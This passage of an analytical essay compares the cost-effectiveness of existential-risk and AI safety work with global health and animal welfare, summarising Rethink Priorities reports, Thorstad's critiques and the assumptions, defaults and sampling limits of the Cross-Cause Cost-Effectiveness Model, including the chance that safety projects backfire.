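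The exchange rate may also change over time, because AI systems could take over much of the safety research that the models assign to people. If human research stopped mattering after five years, a current researcher would keep 67% of their value after the Center's discount, a student who starts in two years would keep 49%, and one who starts in eight years would keep none. The case for the social or the workshop would remain reasonably strong, but Atlas would lose nearly all of its estimated value because its participants were still in high school.

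AI could instead make each researcher more productive. If one person can direct many AI systems, an hour of their time may produce far more in 2030 than it did in 2023. If a researcher's output grew 25% a year, that would exactly cancel the Center's 20% discount, and the student programs would regain most of what they lost in the last column of the table. Hours would also become a poor measure of the work, because output would depend increasingly on how much computing power the researcher could afford, which the QARY doesn't include.

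## How much a prevented extinction is worth: the next few generations or the far future

Most of the models so far estimate only basis points or research years. To compare a basis point with malaria nets, a modeller also has to value the world that survives, and that value depends mostly on how far into the future they count. Two 2023 Rethink Priorities reports address this choice. Laura Duffy's counts only the next few generations, while Arvo Muñoz Morán's covers thousands of years under different assumptions about risk and growth.

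### The next few generations

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities asked whether existential risk projects can be shown to be cost-effective without relying on claims about the distant future. She counted everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years, weighted them equally, and assumed that population and quality of life would stay close to today's. She chose that range because she was in her early twenties and expected her grandchildren to live until about 120 years from then and her great-great-grandchildren until about 180.

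Duffy invented twelve projects that cost $100 million each. The table gives their effects per $1 billion so they can be compared with other estimates.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed if it works | Expected basis points removed | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.15 | 13 |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 0.3 | 47 |
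| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 3.2 | 374 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 3.5 | 422 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 55 | 6,320 |

In Project 1, a success removes about 2 basis points on average, and a backfire adds about 40% as much, or 0.8. The expected effect is therefore a reduction of 0.2 × (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 0.8), or about 0.15 basis points.

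Duffy considers projects 1 and 2 extremely plausible, 3 to 5 plausible, 6 to 9 possible and 10 to 12 implausible. She compares them with the Against Malaria Foundation, which averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000 in her model. Project 1 does slightly worse, the plausible projects do 5 to 10 times better, and the possible ones do 20 to 44 times better. She treats anything within a factor of ten as a tie because the estimates are rough. By that standard, a project clearly beats the foundation only if it reduces risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion.

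Animal welfare is harder to beat on cost-effectiveness. Duffy's results depend on an animal's welfare range, meaning how good or bad its life can be relative to a human's.

| Program | DALYs per $1,000, Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges | DALYs per $1,000, low welfare ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Treating ammonia in shrimp farms (hypothetical) | 1,471 | 18.5 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 1,132 | 73 |
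| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 38 | 0.5 |

With Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges, the hen campaigns and the ammonia project outrank every existential risk project that Duffy finds at least possible, but projects 3 to 9 outrank all three animal programs when the low welfare ranges are used.

The results imply that extinction would eliminate about 1.2 trillion years of healthy life, roughly what 8 billion people would live in 150 years. That is about four times the 280 billion in the earlier break-even calculation, which counted only people alive today. A project therefore needs to remove only about 0.16 basis points of extinction risk per $1 billion to match the cost-effectiveness of nets. The figures for the smallest projects look noisy, though. Project 2 removes twice as much risk as project 1 but averts 3.6 times as many DALYs, perhaps because the simulation contained too few of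 the relevant rare events.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated 17 basis points per $1 billion for AI safety, which the same conversion puts at about 100 times the value of nets. But 17 basis points is more than twice the expected effect of any project Duffy considers possible. Her assumptions are already optimistic in some ways. All her projects do more good than harm on average, even project 1 has a one in five chance of changing the level of existential risk, and returns don't diminish as spending grows.

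### Constant risk

Counting all future generations would seem to make preventing extinction enormously valuable. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that this doesn't follow, and that believing the danger is high can make it harder to defend. He starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century has the same extinction risk *r* and every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*. The expected value of the future is

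$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. A world that survives gets this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it:

$$v + \frac{v(1-r)}{r} = \frac{v}{r}$$

The project is therefore worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

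If extinction risk is the same every century, the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 20% risk per century, a surviving world can expect five centuries of value, and halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of getting them. At 2%, it can expect fifty centuries, but halving this century's risk adds only one percentage point. The expected gain is half a century in both cases. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century, because the survivors would face the same risk in the next.

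Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth less in a more dangerous world. The cut is worth 50 years of expected human survival when the risk is 2% per century, but only five years when it is 20%.

Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the case for enormous value:

- If the Nth century is worth N times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century instead of a tenth of one. If it is worth N² times as much, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries.
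- If the project cuts the risk by a tenth in every century forever, it is worth five-ninths of a century.

If the risk is 0.2%, the same one-tenth cut under N² growth would be worth almost 50,000 centuries. Growth can therefore make prevention extremely valuable, but only for someone who already thinks the risk is fairly low.

### A danger that passes

The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. Under the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now and will later fall to a very low level for good. Suppose it is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. A world that survives this century can then expect *v*/0.001, or 1,000 centuries of value. The cut still raises the chance of survival by 0.2*f*, so it is worth

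$$0.2f \times 1{,}000v = 200fv$$

In general, the cut is worth *fv* times the ratio of present risk to later risk. High risk today does make prevention more valuable here, because surviving it leads to a long and safe future. But if risk does not fall much afterwards, the ratio drops from 200 towards 1.

The multiplier also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries, the multiplier falls from 200 to 160. It is about 83 for five centuries, 28 for ten and 4 for twenty, because the longer the period, the fewer of the worlds saved now would survive the rest of it.

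The next table illustrates these formulas for a project that removes one basis point of this century's risk per $1 billion, with 8 billion people in every century. It compares the results with Duffy's estimate for nets.

| What counts, and what happens to risk | Value relative to malaria nets |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today, with 35 healthy years left each | 1.5 times |
| The next few generations, as in Duffy's model | 6 times |
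| All generations, 20% risk in every century | 21 times |
| All generations, 20% now and 1% afterwards | 420 times |
| All generations, 20% for ten centuries and 0.1% afterwards | 580 times |
| All generations, 20% now and 0.1% afterwards | 4,200 times |
| All generations, 20% now and one in a million afterwards | 4.2 million times |

Counting all future people as well as those alive today raises the multiple 14-fold if risk stays at 20%. Changing the assumption about risk after this century can raise it another 200,000-fold. A donor who gives the far future no weight, as some worldviews in Rethink Priorities' 2026 fund do, can ignore the rows after the first two.

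### Twenty possible futures

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán measures time in years instead of centuries and lets both risk and value change over time. The report combines four paths for risk with five for value. Risk can stay constant, fall after a time of perils, rise again in a second dangerous period, or decline gradually towards a floor. Value can stay constant, grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube, or grow exponentially at first and then level off at a cap.

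In a worked example covering 10,000 years, the annual risk of extinction is 0.22% for the first century, a total of about 20%, and 0.01% after that. Without intervention, the world can expect 5,116.5 years of today's value. An intervention that halves the risk for the next five years raises this to 5,145.2, a gain of about 28.6 years. The intervention has about a 0.56% chance of preventing an extinction, and preventing one is worth a little over 5,100 years.

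For the main comparison, Muñoz Morán uses a much smaller cut, 0.01% of whatever the risk is. The report calls this one basis point, but a reader pointed out that the cut is relative. At an annual risk of 0.22%, it lowers the risk over five years by only about a hundredth of an absolute basis point. If the project costs $100 million, it is about as cost-effective as Duffy's most cautious one. The $100 million is an assumption made here to convert the report's results into multiples of nets' cost-effectiveness.

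| Growth in value | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times nets | 32 times |
| Proportional to time | 10 | 3,200 |
| Proportional to time squared | 89 | 650,000 |
| Proportional to time cubed | 1,200 | 190 million |
| Exponential up to a cap | 640,000 | 31 million |

With no growth, assuming a time of perils raises the value 18-fold. Adding cubic growth, which other researchers have used to model settlement of other planets, multiplies that by about 6 million. The figure in the report's text is 11 million, but its results give 6 million. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by less than a fifth.

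Muñoz Morán also varies how long a cut in risk lasts. Making it last 50 years instead of five multiplies its value by almost ten in most scenarios. Extending it from 50 to 500 years only slightly more than doubles its value in a time of perils without growth, because most of the danger is over by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects reduce risk for more than 50 years, because governments repeal laws, technology changes, and someone else might have taken the same step later anyway.

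These calculations use fixed scenarios with no probabilities attached, so they don't give a single expected value. Muñoz Morán leaves Monte Carlo simulation for future work and warns that the numbers are based on very little data.

Readers of the version Rethink Priorities posted online mostly argued about the assumed floor of 0.01% a year. That floor implies a 99% chance of surviving any given century, but only about a 1 in 10^43 chance of surviving another million years. One reader thought this amounted to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. Muñoz Morán agreed that a lower floor might be more realistic.

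The same reader suggested treating the constant risk per century as unknown, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Surviving each century is then evidence that the risk is low. The chance of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/(n+1) in the nth if it survives until then. The expected number of centuries survived has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that it is only about 13 over the first million centuries. Another reader noted that such distributions can make the expected value infinite, which would make the multiple over global health meaningless.

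### Thorstad's three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reviews published estimates and argues that they overstate the value of preventing extinction by many orders of magnitude. *Ethics* published a later version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, in 2024.

His first complaint concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point over a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that Earth could hold 10^16 future lives over a billion years, so reducing existential risk by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk has to average less than two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The seemingly tiny reduction therefore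 requires risk to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low for ten million centuries, and nobody alive today can influence most of them.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the risk that humanity dies out from some other cause. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. One of their models gives $18 to $50 per life-year. With a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's corrected figure is $7,100 to $20,000. If we further assume that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the figure rises to $35,000 to $100,000. With a total risk of 1% instead, that last range would be $1,800 to $5,000, still well above the $100 or so that global health charities can save a life-year for.

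Thorstad's third objection is that modellers confuse the number of people a planet could support with the number who will probably live there. Fertility is falling almost everywhere. He cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If the population is dying out anyway, a permanent fall in extinction risk adds little. Even with no further extinction risk, and 30 billion future lives of 80 years each, spending $1 billion to cut extinction risk by one basis point would be worth about 13 times as much as spending it on bed nets.

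Assumptions about population growth in space have a similar problem. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, modelled a future in which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, extinction prevention beats a global health program if later extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad gives each colony a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, which slows the expansion 20-fold and lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

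### A modest chance of lasting safety

These large corrections matter much less if risk has some chance of falling to almost nothing. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post cited Carl Shulman's guess that long-run risk might be one in a million per century, and noted that even a low probability of this can produce a huge expected value. In the earlier table, reducing risk by a basis point per $1 billion is 4.2 million times as good as nets in that future. For someone who gives that future a 1% chance and otherwise expects 20% risk forever, the average is still about 42,000 times as good. This future contributes less than the next few generations do in Duffy's model only if its probability is below about 1 in 700,000.

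The arithmetic is right, and Thorstad's constant-risk result doesn't refute it, because an average over several futures depends mostly on the best ones. The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) mentions an estimate of 10^52 future people. Dividing a number that large by a million makes little difference. But almost all of the value then comes from a future that the donor thinks is unlikely, and a sceptic can fairly ask where the 1% came from. The table's last row also assumes a stable population of 8 billion for a million centuries, so the 1% has to include the probability of that too.

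One reason to expect risk to fall comes from a comment on Thorstad's *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, which suggests that richer societies will spend more on staying alive, until further safety costs more than it is worth. How far the risk would fall depends on the future cost of safety, which nobody knows.

Spreading beyond Earth could also reduce the risk of extinction. If three planets each faced an independent 10% risk per century, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be one in a thousand. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post argued on these grounds that having many settlements would eventually be the best defence against extinction, except against AI that nobody can stop and events that could destroy everything within reach. A hostile AI could follow the settlers, so the risks to different planets would remain correlated. Muñoz Morán added that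 any single project is unlikely to bring settlement much closer. Rethink Priorities' CCM lets users set the chance and speed of settling other stars.

In *is there actually a standard or convincing response to david*, an online discussion of Thorstad's work, one participant replied that low fertility probably won't last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad had already answered that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too and that children don't reliably inherit their parents' preferences. The participant also thought people might create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad accepts that digital populations could grow much faster than human ones, and says this would make their safety and welfare more important, possibly at the expense of humans.

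### Does a cut in risk now reach the far future?

Everything so far assumes that a world saved this century has the same prospects as one that would have survived anyway. Another participant in the same discussion rejects this assumption. People often calculate the value of the future as the chance of reaching lasting safety multiplied by the value of what follows, then assume that reducing risk now raises that chance proportionally. The participant knew of no model that shows this proportional effect, and thought the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 would be to postpone it to 2026.

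*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* also argues that a project makes nearby, similarly valuable futures more likely but hardly affects very distant ones. It cites global health programs, whose measurable effects fade over years or decades, and endorses the CCM's assumption that existential risk projects have no effect after the year 3023.

The comparison with global health is weak. The effects of a health program can fade because people who missed out catch up later, but an extinct species can't catch up. The argument about postponement is better, and how much it matters depends on the danger. If someone deflects an asteroid, the world is about as likely to have a long future as if the asteroid had never existed. Thorstad himself accepts that early asteroid tracking may have been worth funding for its long-term benefits. But if a project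 delays a dangerous AI system by a year and the developers still don't know how to control it, the danger remains.

Worlds saved by AI safety work could therefore have worse prospects than worlds that never needed saving. If they were only a thousandth as likely to reach lasting safety, the table's multiple of 4,200 would fall to about 4, plus the value of the extra years before then. If a project reduces extinction risk by one basis point per $1 billion, but only by postponing extinction for one year, it averts 0.8 DALYs per $1,000, about a twenty-fourth as many as nets. It would have to postpone extinction by about 24 years to match nets if it didn't change the chance of lasting safety.

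## Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model of 2023

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM) is a web tool that lets users vary both a project's effect on the risk and assumptions about the future, then compare the result with global health and animal welfare. In the same series, Duffy varied the effect on risk over a short future, and Muñoz Morán varied the future for a fixed project. Rethink Priorities built the CCM mainly to show how people's assumptions produce a range of results, and calls it inadequate for definitive comparisons.

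### How the model works

The CCM has a sub-model for each of the three causes, and all of them report the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000.

The global health sub-model is the simplest. It takes cost-effectiveness estimates from GiveWell and similar sources and puts a range around each, without simulating how bed nets or cash transfers work. The animal sub-model starts with the number of farmed animals, the share a campaign would reach, how much the campaign would improve their lives and what it costs. It then scales the result by the chance that the species is sentient and by its welfare range. The existential risk sub-model, the most detailed, counts the years of human life a project could save by preventing extinction or a smaller catastrophe that kills many people.

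Each simulation makes 150,000 draws from distributions that users can change, and also samples whether the project succeeds.

For existential risk, users divide the future into eras, each with its own fixed annual risk of extinction. If the eras last *L*₁, *L*₂, … years and have annual risks *r*₁, *r*₂, …, the chance of surviving all of them is

$$(1-r_1)^{L_1}(1-r_2)^{L_2}\cdots$$

In an invented example, the annual risk of extinction is 0.2% for a century, 0.05% for the next two centuries and 0.01% for the following seven, which gives humanity a 69% chance of surviving the full thousand years. In the model, a project changes the annual risk by some proportion for a few decades at most, so its main benefit is to help humanity get through the coming decades.

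### An AI project in 150,000 runs

One of the CCM's ready-made examples is an "AI misalignment megaproject" that costs $8 billion to $28 billion. Mo Putera, a user who wrote down the default settings and results, recorded a 97.3% chance that the project has no effect on the risk. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good.

About 146,000 of the 150,000 runs therefore score zero at the first step. In the other 4,000 or so, the project changes the risk, lowering it in about 2,800 runs and raising it in about 1,200. Even then, it usually doesn't change whether a catastrophe happens in those decades. Putera found that the project made no difference in more than 99.6% of runs, so it led to a gain or loss in fewer than 600.

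In a successful run, the computer might draw a cost of $15 billion and have humanity die out in 2050 without the project but survive with it until at least 3023, when the CCM by default stops counting. If the population stays at 8 billion, the project saves about 7.8 trillion years of life, or 519,000 for every $1,000 spent. A run in which the project causes the same extinction scores minus 519,000. Putera's average over all runs was 154. If every gain and loss were of this size, about 45 more successes than backfires would produce that average.

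### Two records of the default results

Vasco Grilo posted his own list of default results under Rethink Priorities' announcement. The table sets it beside Putera's, in DALYs averted per $1,000.

| Project | Putera | Grilo | Runs with no effect (Putera) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 2 | 0% |
| GiveWell's bar | 21 | 21 | 0% |
| A good global health project | 39 | 39 | 0% |
| Black soldier fly welfare | 5.6 | 46 | 84% |
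| Shrimp welfare | 7.8 | 9 | 81% |
| Carp welfare | 36 | 37 | 69% |
| Chicken campaigns | 719 | 714 | 19% |
| Nanotechnology safety megaproject | 73 | 3,199 | over 99.9% |
| Portfolio of biorisk projects | 132 | 5,919 | over 99.9% |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | 1,611 | over 99.6% |

In Putera's record, chicken campaigns do nearly five times as much good per dollar as the AI project, and the AI project does seven times as much as GiveWell's bar requires. In Grilo's record, the AI project does more than twice as much good per dollar as the chicken campaigns.

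Grilo warned that the existential risk figures change from run to run, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap for the AI project. If about 110 runs out of 150,000 were decisive and 70% of those were successes, the typical sampling error would be only about a quarter of the average. The defaults probably changed between the two records, since the figures for black soldier flies also differ eightfold and Rethink Priorities had told another commenter that it would probably update some of the example projects soon.

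The AI result also depends on the cutoff date. If the project's value builds up evenly over the thousand years, a cutoff at about 140 years would reduce Putera's 154 to GiveWell's 21. Matching the chicken campaigns would require a cutoff at about 4,700 years.

### Why the average won't settle

Users can move the cutoff beyond 3023. The CCM then lets humanity spread to other stars at the same speed in every direction, so the settled region is a growing sphere. If *v* is the speed and ρ the number of people per unit of volume, the total years of life lived by time *T* are

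$$\int_0^T \rho\,\tfrac{4}{3}\pi (vt)^3\,dt = \tfrac{\pi}{3}\,\rho\,v^3\,T^4$$

Doubling the number of people per star doubles this total, doubling the speed of expansion multiplies it by 8, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by 16. A draw with ten times the speed and ten times the duration is therefore worth ten million times as much. This is why Rethink Priorities found that speed and duration determine the average, while other inputs, such as the value of an individual life, hardly matter. Giving fast expansion almost any probability, however small, makes existential risk work look extremely cost-effective. Nobody knows how feasible such expansion would be or how long our descendants would last.

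When the model assumes a long future, the average changes sign from one simulation of 150,000 runs to the next. That is too few runs to tell whether the average is positive, so the team needed billions.

One reason, as a commenter noted, is that so few runs avert an extinction that the simulation takes only a few useful samples of how much the future is worth. Another, according to Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, is that future populations vary so much between draws that the most extreme draw can determine the sign of the average. If the project backfires in the run with that draw, the average is negative. Shiller estimated that if projects backfire in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of simulations will have a negative average.

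The same shortage of useful runs can leave the far future out of the results entirely. One user modeled a small biorisk project, raising the speed of expansion to 90% of the speed of light and the length of the future to 100 million years. He never got more than about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Shiller thought the user's simulations contained some averted catastrophes but no averted extinctions, so the far future never counted. When Shiller raised the chance of extinction, the results became very large.

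The commenter who pointed out that useful runs are rare proposed splitting the calculation, using all 150,000 draws to estimate the value of survival, calculating the change in extinction risk separately, and then combining the two. This would help a great deal, but 150,000 draws might still be too few. Suppose speed and duration are both lognormal, each with a 90% range from a third of its median to three times its median. By the formula above, the average value of survival is then about 260 times the median, and half of that average comes from the top 1 in 2,400 draws. The typical error after 150,000 draws would still be about 70%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 7 million draws. Without the split, if the chance of averting extinction were 1 in 100,000, it would take 100,000 times as many.

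When the reader asked why the CCM doesn't calculate its results directly, Shiller also named two parts of the model that he thought would be hard to solve that way: the time until extinction across several eras, with and without the project, and the separate treatment of extinctions and smaller catastrophes. The reader thought the eras were manageable, since the probabilities change smoothly within each one.

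Michael Dickens, who helped build the CCM as a contractor, had wanted exact methods too. He said the team lacked the capacity to write good numerical integration code, so he later wrote it in his spare time. The exact simplifications were fairly easy, but the numerical methods were much harder because users can enter any distribution, and many need special handling. Moving the CCM to his code would still take a long time, since much of the model stores distributions as lists of samples. The team said it was adding direct calculations where it could and would soon let users run billions of samples.

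### Extreme draws and missing correlations

Rare combinations of extreme draws matter for less speculative projects too. Rethink Priorities was surprised that some results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts accounted for a large share of the expected value.

Users can see how much the average depends on extreme outcomes by leaving out the ends of the distribution. Hayley Clatterbuck recommends trying this in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a talk on the team's work. In Putera's record, the AI project's average falls from 154 to 27 without the most extreme 0.1% of outcomes, and to zero without the most extreme 1%. About 150 of the 150,000 runs account for more than four-fifths of the value. For the biorisk portfolio and the nanotechnology project, removing 0.1% reduces the average to zero.

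The ends of each range therefore matter most, and the team admits that the ones it chose may be somewhat arbitrary. Entering a distribution can also make people falsely confident that they have accounted for their ignorance.

The CCM draws nearly every input independently, although some inputs probably depend on each other. The team's most worrying example is a link between backfire and expansion into space. Suppose 1% of futures have fast expansion and are worth 10,000 units each, the rest are worth 1 unit each, and 70% of a project's effects are good while 30% are equally large harms. If backfire and expansion are independent, the expected value per effect is about +40. If harms instead make up 60% of the effects in fast-expansion futures and stay at 30% elsewhere, the overall share of harms rises only from 30% to 30.3%, but the expected value falls to about −20.

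Correlations can also affect comparisons between causes. If a high moral weight for shrimp also made digital minds seem more plausible, someone who gave shrimp a high weight should expect larger populations in space. Shrimp welfare and AI safety would then both be more valuable in the same draws.

A reader found a related problem, which is that the CCM appears to draw separate values for each project even when two projects share an assumption. For example, two animal campaigns might depend on the same guess about sentience, but the model could draw a high value for one and a low value for the other. The reader thought this probably understated how confident users could be that one project is more cost-effective than another.

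Rethink Priorities concluded that unmodelled correlations could reverse its rankings, but that without a specific proposal for modelling them, the version that assumes independence may be the best available. This is a fair reason to publish the model, but a much weaker reason to rely on its ranking of causes.

### Defaults that the team disowns

The team had planned to supply somewhat authoritative default settings based on the best evidence and expert opinion. Its members couldn't agree on the values, so they decided not to endorse the defaults and to tell users not to take them seriously. Where members disagreed, such as on how far ahead to look, the team chose a middle value. Some defaults are members' best guesses, which they didn't always reach systematically.

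Grilo noticed that, as a result, a small project to prevent natural disasters scored 1,558, close to the two AI misalignment projects at 1,718 and 1,611, even though the risk of extinction from natural causes is arguably tiny. He decided to put very little trust in the defaults for existential risk. Shiller agreed that people should trust them very little, but saw nothing obviously wrong with this figure. Over a thousand years, much of the value of preventing natural disasters comes from averting relatively small ones that kill many people without threatening the species.

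Even the global health figures are rough. Grilo pointed out that the CCM rated cash transfers at 2 DALYs per $1,000, while the team's own calculation from GiveWell's numbers gave 1.2. The team replied that these values were accurate only to about an order of magnitude. Readers also found plain mistakes, including a median far outside the range of 90% of the results, apparently because of a labelling error in the display.

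One user objected that disowning the defaults doesn't stop people from using them, least of all the people the team most wants to influence. Shiller called this a fair criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults, based on what different people believe, and letting users switch between them. That would at least make the disagreement visible, whereas a single set of middle values may produce a result that nobody on the team believes.

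Clatterbuck presents the CCM as a way to structure uncertainty and find the assumptions most worth investigating. The exact defaults matter less for that purpose, as long as users change them. But Rethink Priorities also planned to use the CCM to help assess its own research projects, which requires someone to choose the model's inputs.

### How much of the future to count

Michael St Jules, a commenter, thought the thousand-year horizon suited nobody because it was extremely short for people who count all future generations and several times too long for people who want a case based on the next few generations. The team replied that its members had disagreed and had compromised.

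Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the CCM could undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20. He believed that advanced technology could make the future worth as much as 10^70 happy human lives, with most of that value coming from sources other than biological humans.

Shiller accepted that the model undervalues the far future, but thought it more flexible than Stein-Perlman suggested. Users who extend the cutoff can choose expansion at nearly the speed of light and a quintillion minds around every star. The CCM can represent only constant or cubic growth, and it breaks down in the very distant future. Shiller guessed that the expected value of surviving that long is infinite, if it is defined at all. He also argued that assuming larger populations would not change the choice donors face. Existential risk work already has an enormous average value in the long run, so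 their decision depends on how they feel about the small chance of success.

Grilo replied that people may consider a future of 10^70 lives about as likely as one of 10^50 because they have no feel for either number. Under one common distribution, a Pareto with a tail index of 1, the probability density is 10^40 times lower at 10^70 than at 10^50. Each tenfold range of values then adds the same amount to the expected value, so the largest futures no longer dominate. Grilo admitted that someone could choose a different distribution, but then its upper limit, another arbitrary choice, would largely determine the answer.

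Extending the horizon also makes the comparison between causes less fair. The CCM counts up to a thousand years of benefits from preventing extinction, or more if users allow it, but takes the effects of health programs as given. A reader mentioned an estimate that each dollar of cash transfers produces $2.50 of additional output in the local economy, which might lead to lastingly faster growth there. The team replied that it had modelled the benefits people usually claim for each cause. If it added side effects, the results would depend heavily on which ones it chose and how it modelled them.

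Those side effects could be large. Grilo quoted a calculation by Carl Shulman about saving a child 10,000 years ago, when perhaps 7 million people were alive. The extra person would have brought later economic progress forward by about 1/500,000 of a year. For a modern population of 7 billion, that is worth 14,000 years of life, or 700 times the 20 years the child might have gained.

A life saved today speeds up progress far less, because it adds proportionally less to a much larger population. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, also doubted that speeding up progress matters much in the long run, since most of the danger now comes from human activity and would arrive sooner too. Stein-Perlman conceded that the gap between causes is not as large as 10^20, mostly because health and animal programs also have long-term effects. He still considered it a flaw that the model left these effects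 out.

### Is $8 billion worth so little?

Nuño Sempere thought the AI defaults were too pessimistic. He calculated that the megaproject would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6%, for $8 billion to $20 billion, and thought that spending so much could reduce the risk more. Putera pointed out that Sempere had rounded the chance of any effect up from 2.7% to 3%, and had left out the chance of the project backfiring. Correcting either would lower the estimate, which would strengthen Sempere's complaint.

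Shiller replied that money alone may not solve the problem. If alignment is very hard, no amount of money may be enough, and if it is easy, others will solve it without the project. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, somebody has to persuade AI developers to adopt the solution.

Cotton-Barratt's rule for problems of unknown difficulty gives some support to both sides. Suppose the field has spent $1 billion and a solution costs at most $1 trillion. If nobody else spends anything, an extra $15 billion has a 40% chance of solving the problem, which makes the CCM's default of 2.7% look far too low. But if others will spend another $99 billion before the deadline, the extra $15 billion matters only if the solution costs between $100 billion and $115 billion, which has a 2% chance of being true. The default is therefore reasonable for someone who expects AI companies and governments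 to spend heavily on safety anyway.

According to Clatterbuck, existential risk researchers typically estimate in surveys that an effective project reduces existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. If each averted extinction saves 7.8 trillion years of life, as in the run described earlier, Putera's 154 DALYs per $1,000 implies about 0.2 basis points per $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, and Grilo's 1,611 implies about 2.

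Shiller accepted that the megaproject should perhaps have a somewhat higher chance of making a difference and a lower chance that the difference is good, since a few billion dollars would probably be disruptive. Those adjustments might not raise the project's expected value. If harms are as large as benefits, a project with a 10% chance of any effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good has slightly less expected value than the default project.

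## The chance that AI safety work backfires

By default, the CCM's AI misalignment megaproject has a 97.3% chance of no effect, and a 70% chance that any effect is good. A backfire raises the risk by only 30% as much as a success lowers it. If a full success counts as 1, the expected effect is

$$0.027 \times (0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0.3) \approx 0.0165$$

or 1.65% of a full success. If bad outcomes did no harm, it would be 1.89%, so the harm reduces it by 13%. At these settings, the project causes about one extinction for every eight it prevents.

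More generally, if *p* is the chance of any effect, *g* the chance that an effect is good and *h* the harm of a backfire relative to the benefit of a success, the expected effect is

$$p\,[\,g - (1-g)\,h\,]$$

This is negative when *h* is greater than *g*/(1 − *g*), which is 7/3 for the megaproject. The table varies only *h*. The last column scales the average of 154 DALYs per $1,000 that Putera recorded.

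| Harm relative to benefit | Expected effect, as a share of a full success | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89% | 177 |
| 0.3 (the default) | 1.65% | 154 |
| 1 | 1.08% | 101 |
| 2 | 0.27% | 25 |
| 7/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.54% | −50 |
| 5 | −2.16% | −202 |

If harms are as large as benefits, the project loses about a third of its default value. If harms are twice as large, it only just passes GiveWell's bar of 21. A donor who gives losses extra weight would reject it at a lower level of harm.

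Raising the chances of success and backfire in proportion would move every figure in the table further from zero without changing its sign. Michael St Jules noticed that the megaproject was more likely to have no effect than the CCM's small AI project was. St Jules expected a larger project to have a higher chance of both success and backfire, and Rethink Priorities agreed.

Uncertainty about *h* matters too. Suppose the modeller keeps the median at 0.3 but uses a lognormal distribution with a 90% range from 0.01 to 9. The average harm is then about 2.5 times the benefit of a success, so the project does more harm than good on average, even though *h* exceeds 7/3 in only 16% of draws. One commenter wanted to set the distribution of harms separately from that of benefits. The team agreed that this would be more realistic but preferred a simpler model. They also doubted that the shape of the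 distribution would matter much, because each run ends with the project either making a difference or not. They are right if the average harm stays the same, but a longer tail usually raises it.

### Harm that happens even when the project fails

In the CCM, the megaproject raises the risk in less than 1% of runs, but capabilities spillover could be far more common. A safety team that publishes a better training method may help other developers build dangerous systems sooner, even if the method never makes those systems safer. The megaproject's expected effect is 1.65% of a full success, so a harm about one-sixtieth as large as a full success would cancel that effect if it occurred in every run.

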